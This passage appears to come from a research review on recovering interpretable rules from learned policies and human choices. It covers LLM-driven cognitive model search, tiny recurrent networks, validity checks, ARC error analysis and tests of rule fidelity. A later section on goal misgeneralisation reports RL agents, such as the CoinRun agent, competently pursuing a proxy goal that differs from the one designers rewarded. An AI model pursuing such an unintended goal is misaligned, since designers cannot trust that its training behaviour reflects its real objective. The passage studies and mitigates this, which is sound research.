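The language model that writes the programs may also influence what they contain. Most of the well-fitting programs for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro included opponent models, and nearly all included value learning. But the prompt described the writing model as an expert in behavioural game theory and asked it for models of human behaviour. In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) warn that such searches inherit biases from a language model's training data. They add that different programs can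 predict the same behaviour, and suggest using recordings of brain activity to choose between them.

### Very small neural networks

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained recurrent networks of one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people. They then read the strategy from how the units' values changed, without writing programs. A network this small can carry only one to four numbers from one choice to the next. The study covered eight datasets from six tasks, with monkeys, rats, mice and nearly 4,000 people.

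In the animal tasks, the best networks had only 2 to 4 units. They outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting choices and did about as well as larger networks. For people, whose tasks had more options, networks of 5 to 20 units did best, but networks of 2 to 4 units still beat classical models with the same number of state variables.

In a one-unit network, the single number corresponds to the agent's current preference between two actions:

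L = log(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

L is zero when the agent is indifferent and positive when it prefers A. Ji-An and colleagues plot the change in L after each trial against L itself, with a separate curve for each combination of action and reward. If the preference moves a fixed fraction α of the way towards a target T, then

change in L = α(T − L)

Plotted against L, the change in L is a straight line that slopes down and crosses zero at T. With α = 0.2 and T = 2, L rises by 0.4 from 0, by 0.2 from 1, and does not change at 2. A curved line means that the learning rate depends on the current preference. The fitted networks showed varying learning rates and a tendency to repeat actions that was stronger or weaker depending on the agent's current state, both of which the classical models had missed.

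The method needs more data than classical models because a network with only one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while a classical model typically has 2 to 10 parameters. A network trained on one individual needed 500 to 3,000 trials before it predicted choices better than classical models did. Ji-An and colleagues used distillation to reduce this number. They trained a large network on every individual's choices, then trained a small network for each individual to match the large network's choice probabilities. For one mouse, this cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. However, the small network may then reflect what is typical of the group as well as that mouse's own strategy.

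Ji-An and colleagues also generated choices from artificial agents whose rules they knew. The small networks predicted these choices as well as the true rules did, and the best network had the same number of internal quantities as the true rule.

### Rejecting invalid models and redundant parameters

A program can predict choices well because it has access to the answers. If it receives a participant's whole record as a list, it could look up the choice it is supposed to predict, or infer it from a later reward. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, present a system called DisCo that checks every program before scoring it:

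1. It runs the program repeatedly on the same input and requires the same probabilities each time.
2. It requires the program to predict a choice without reading that choice.
3. It corrupts later parts of the record and requires earlier predictions to stay the same.
4. It bans negative list positions, because in Python, position −1 is the last item in a list.

If two parameters matter only through their product, like those in one of the evolved opinion rules, neither value alone is informative about a person. DisCo also looks for redundant parameters, namely pairs whose fitted values are strongly correlated and parameters that hardly differ between people. It asks a language model to remove or merge them and keeps the shorter program if its score is about as good.

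That score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(likelihood)

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of choices. A lower BIC is better. DisCo fits the parameters to the first half of each person's choices and calculates the BIC on the second half. Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on a planning task (548 people), a learning task in which the best option kept changing (386 people) and a memory task (1,358 people). They held back a fifth of the people in each task for the final comparison. The DisCo figures are averages over five runs, each with 200 candidate programs.

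| Task | Best standard model | DisCo, starting without a standard model | DisCo, starting from a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

DisCo's average was better than the standard model's in every case, although at least one learning run that started from the standard model was slightly worse. Starting from existing theory helped in planning but led to worse programs in the other two tasks.

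A lower BIC does not always mean better predictions. The second half of the learning task contains 45 choices per person, so removing one parameter lowers the BIC by ln(45), or 3.8 points, even if the predictions stay the same. That would account for most of the drop in BIC from 76.1 to 70.6.

Kwon and colleagues also ran DisCo without the validity checks. The resulting models tended to break the rules of the task, and their parameters were less consistently related to separate psychological measures of the same people.

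### Rules behind wrong answers

These methods use many choices to find each program. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead look for a program that explains a single wrong answer. They use ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each answer is a grid with many cells, so it contains far more information than a choice between two options.

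Their method starts from a program that solves the puzzle correctly:

1. A language model receives the correct program and a wrong answer, and suggests several sets of line edits that might produce that answer.
2. The system applies each set of edits and deletes any lines that no longer affect the result.
3. It runs the edited program and keeps it only if the output matches the wrong answer in every cell.

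In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer matched a program that colours the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but fails on the third.

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to 6,261 different wrong answers from 1,387 people, after filtering out those that looked like slips rather than misunderstandings. They found programs for 49% of the wrong attempts. For the puzzles with hand-written solutions, trying every possible single-line edit to those solutions (more than 16 million) explained 26% of the attempts, about half as many as their method explained on the same puzzles.

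On those puzzles, the programs behind wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The procedure can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers, where the programs shrank by only 5%. The difference suggests that people often settle for a simpler rule. However, the method could not find a wrong rule longer than the right one, and such rules may be among the 51% of attempts it left unexplained.

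About 21% of the explained attempts matched a program that fitted some but not all of the puzzle's examples. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, 41% of these partial rules fitted the first example or examples shown, and 17% fitted the last. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may check the examples in order and stop early. In another 1.7% of explained attempts, the program fitted every example, so the answer was arguably as reasonable as the official one. The most common type of error, at 45%, was using the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of how rare it is.

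They then compared people with two open-weight language models, one of which can reason at low, medium or high effort. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for wrong answers were than those from the check on correct answers. It covers the 56 puzzles on which people and every version of the models made mistakes.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Wrong answers explained | Extra shortening |
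|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29% |

The three GPT-OSS-120B rows are the most informative because only the reasoning effort changes. With less reasoning effort, the model solved fewer puzzles and its wrong answers matched simpler rules. This fits the idea that both people and models simplify when working out the full rule would take too much effort.

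The edits also gave some indication of whether a human or a machine had made a given error. Given one human and one machine error from the same puzzle, classifiers based on the edits ranked them correctly 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the two versions that solved more puzzles than people did, the figure was only 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

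Wang and colleagues tested their rock-paper-scissors programs on games that the search had not used. LeGris and colleagues instead chose each program because it reproduced one known wrong answer, and they typically found two different programs for the same grid. The patterns across thousands of errors are therefore more reliable than the explanation of any one person's mistake. A follow-up puzzle on which the two programs give different answers could help to show which rule, if either, the person was using.

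## How to check that the recovered rule is the policy's own

A rule that fits the policy's recorded behavior may still not be the rule the policy uses. Researchers can test for this in four main ways, but each can miss some errors.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity in situations the policy visited | The rule describes the policy's choices under ordinary conditions | Rare situations, and the effect of any input that hardly varied |
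| Fidelity in deliberately varied situations | The rule depends on the same inputs in the same way | Inputs that nobody varied, and differences that build up over many steps |
| Return | The rule does the job about as well | Different choices that earn the same reward |
| Predicting behaviour after an intervention | The rule captures what the policy responds to over a whole sequence of actions | Responses to changes that nobody tried |

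The non-inferiority test and model checking both limit how much return a pruned tree may lose. They are versions of the return test, so neither shows that the tree makes the same choices as the policy.

An intervention changes something while the policy is running. An experimenter might move the food while the forager is walking towards it, then compare its next actions with the rule's predictions. Researchers can also change a network's internal activity, as they did with the Sokoban networks. Only internal evidence can support a claim about how a policy computes its action. For example, the rules "d is less than 2e" and "d−e is less than e" give the same action in every situation, so behavioural tests cannot show which one the policy computes.

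### Why fidelity and return can disagree

A hypothetical forager lives in a shelter whose door opens for one time step in every hundred, when food appears outside. Its policy is to move when the door is open and rest when it is shut. While the door is shut, moving has no effect and uses no more energy than resting.

The rule "always rest" agrees with this policy on 99% of steps, but a forager that followed it would never eat. The rule "always move" agrees on only 1% of steps and earns exactly the same return as the policy.

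Fidelity therefore needs a baseline, such as the score of a rule that always gives the policy's most common action. Here that score is 99%. Reporting fidelity separately for each action also helps, since "always rest" matches all of the policy's rests and none of its moves. In an extreme case, one of the policies that Qian and colleagues trained on Ms. Pac-Man took the same action at every step. Every simple copy matched it trivially, so they drew no conclusions from that comparison.

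A recovered rule can also earn a higher return than the policy it was copied from. On the version of Lunar Lander with a fixed set of engine commands, Ringer and Tokic copied a network that earned 149 points on average into a tree that earned 233. They suggest that the network had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. The higher return is evidence that the tree does not describe the network accurately, as with the logistic regression that outscored a DQN on the same game.

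### Two rules that fit the same record

Suppose the forager's energy, e, was exactly 10 in every record. It moved whenever the distance to food, d, was less than 20 units and rested otherwise. The rules "move if d is less than 2e" and "move if d is less than 20" both fit every record. Ten thousand more records at energy 10 would not distinguish them, because both rules always give the same action at that energy.

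One observation at energy 4 and distance 12 is enough to distinguish the two rules. Twice the energy is 8, so the first rule predicts that the forager will rest, while the second predicts that it will move. At energy 4, any distance from 8 up to just under 20 would also distinguish them. At distance 5 or 25, the rules make the same prediction, so an observation there wouldn't help.

Ruling out one of these rules does not prove the other, because more rules fit the same record:

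| Move if | Threshold at energy 10 | Threshold at energy 4 |
|---|---|---|
| d < 2e | 20 | 8 |
| d < e + 10 | 20 | 14 |
| d < 20 | 20 | 20 |
| d < 30 − e | 20 | 26 |

If the forager moves at distance 12, three of the four rules still fit. Distance 17 is a better first test, because two rules predict rest there and two predict movement. A second test at distance 11 or 23, depending on the first result, then leaves only one rule.

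The same approach works for other policies:

1. List the rules that fit the record about equally well. If an input stayed constant, or always changed together with another, include some rules that use it and some that don't.
2. Find situations in which these rules choose different actions, either by algebra or by running the rules on a large sample of possible situations.
3. Leave out situations that the agent could never meet, and those so close to a threshold that a small measurement error could change the answer.
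4. Pick the situation that divides the rules most evenly. If several do equally well, choose the one closest to a recorded situation, so that a surprising result has fewer possible causes.
5. Put the agent in that situation and drop the rules that predicted the wrong action. If the policy chooses partly at random, repeat the test. If it has memory, control what it observes beforehand as well.
6. Continue until one rule is left, or until the remaining rules agree in every situation that can arise.
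7. Test the surviving rule in fresh situations, because the right rule may never have been on the list.

Researchers who have only a log can search it for a situation from step 4. If there isn't one, they can't tell from the log which rule the policy follows, and choosing the shortest would be a guess.

### How rare situations escape an average

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse a similar problem for goals, comparing the goal the designer intended with a "proxy goal" that usually calls for the same behaviour. They call a level (one version of the environment) non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. A level is distinguishing by a margin C if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the highest possible return on the intended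 goal.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and β afterwards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is at most ε, some policy pursues the proxy perfectly and comes within ε of the best possible return in training, but falls more than β×C short of the best possible return afterwards. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

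If only 1% of the test situations distinguish two rules, the wrong rule can disagree with the policy in all of them and still score 99% on fidelity.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this problem by training on levels chosen by an adversary that looks for where the policy falls furthest below the best possible return. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but they sometimes failed too. A similar search could test a recovered rule by looking for situations where following it instead of the policy would reduce the return most.

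### When a search returns several equivalent programs

When an automated search returns programs that researchers cannot distinguish using behaviour alone, Jagadish and colleagues suggest using brain recordings to choose between them. This can work because the programs predict internal values as well as choices. For instance, a program that estimates how much food each patch holds predicts the value of that estimate after every visit. Researchers can look for a matching signal in the recordings, and a program that stores something else should predict a different signal. With an artificial agent, they can examine the network's activity directly, although finding a quantity there does not show that the policy uses it.

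Another remedy is to run the experiments on which the candidate programs disagree most, as in the procedure above. Jagadish and colleagues warn that this can favour odd cases that separate the programs well but teach researchers little. They therefore propose having another model judge how interesting each result is, but acknowledge that it might reward superficial novelty.

### Agents that learned a different rule from the obvious one

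Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that a rule inferred from training behaviour can be wrong even when it fits that behaviour perfectly. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. All 100,000 training levels had the coin at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Anyone who had watched only the training levels would have concluded that the agent's rule was "go to the coin".

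In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured the result on 50,000 new levels. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that only moved right, with random jumps, did almost as well, collecting the coin in 55.50% by running into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the small difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

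This behaviour fits "move right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, which supports "move right" over "go to the wall".

However, the future reward estimated by another part of the network was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Someone who inferred the rule from these estimates would have wrongly concluded that the agent's rule was "go to the wall".

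When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent ignored it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a successful replication of the main CoinRun result. It also reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy with the wrong goal can do well in training, but not that training will produce one.

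It is hard to predict which regularity an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape tended to matter more than colour in a different set of mazes.

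Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects with 100 episodes per pair.

The choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. A simple rule can therefore describe much of an agent's behaviour outside training, but finding that rule requires testing the agent in those conditions.

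Agents trained on one target and then a second were still attracted to features of the first, even when the second target did not share them. A record of the second training stage alone could miss this preference.

### Can people use the recovered rule?

Readability and accuracy are separate properties of a rule. People can easily follow a rule that misdescribes the policy, and an accurate rule may be too complicated to use.

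Qian and colleagues designed a study in which 50 people saw situations from Ms. Pac-Man alongside a decision tree and predicted which action the tree would take. The study measured their accuracy, response times and trust in the tree, rated on a five-point scale. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same prediction task and a second task in which people watch clips of the original policy and its copy and rate their trust in each.

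The prediction task tests whether people can follow the tree. Answers are scored against the tree's action, not the original policy's, so someone could get every answer right even if the tree describes the policy badly. They could also do so without understanding the game, by checking whether an unexplained number such as F13 is above 0.81. Trust ratings have a similar weakness, since people may trust an inaccurate copy. Qian and colleagues' study also covers only one type of model in one game, so it cannot show whether people find other types easier.

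In a stricter test, people would study the rule and then, without it in front of them, predict the original policy's actions in new situations. Comparing their accuracy with that of people who had only watched the agent play would show how much the rule helped.

Correcting a policy is harder still, because people have to work out which part to change and what else the change will affect. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* concludes that people can explain and edit its extracted programs. Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by adding a test, but they were experts and a logic solver had found the fault for them. Skirzyński and colleagues' flowcharts helped ordinary participants, but they were solving the task themselves, not predicting or correcting the original policy.

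Human studies are expensive, so Kohler and colleagues looked for substitutes. They produced about 40,000 simpler copies of trained networks as linear policies, ordinary and oblique decision trees, and small neural networks. They scored each copy by its computing time per action, as a proxy for the effort a person needs to work out one decision, and by its size in bytes, as a proxy for the effort needed to read the whole policy.

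Trees seemed more readable than networks when measured by computing time, but networks could seem more readable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues point out that the first result agrees with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models based on equations. The second agrees with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to take in as a whole than a very deep tree.

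This is only indirect support, because nobody asked people to read these policies. Among the small networks, software took longer to verify those that were larger or slower to run, so the measures did track difficulty for software. But they may not track how hard a policy is for a person to read.

The measures also depend heavily on the task. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the measures from task features, the number of observed variables accounted for 81% of the total feature importance in predicting computing time and 36% in predicting size. A policy can therefore score badly because its task has many inputs, even if the idea behind its choices is simple.

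Kohler and colleagues also cite evidence that people rate models of the same type differently depending on their size. But in Virgolin and colleagues' survey, nested functions mattered much more than length.
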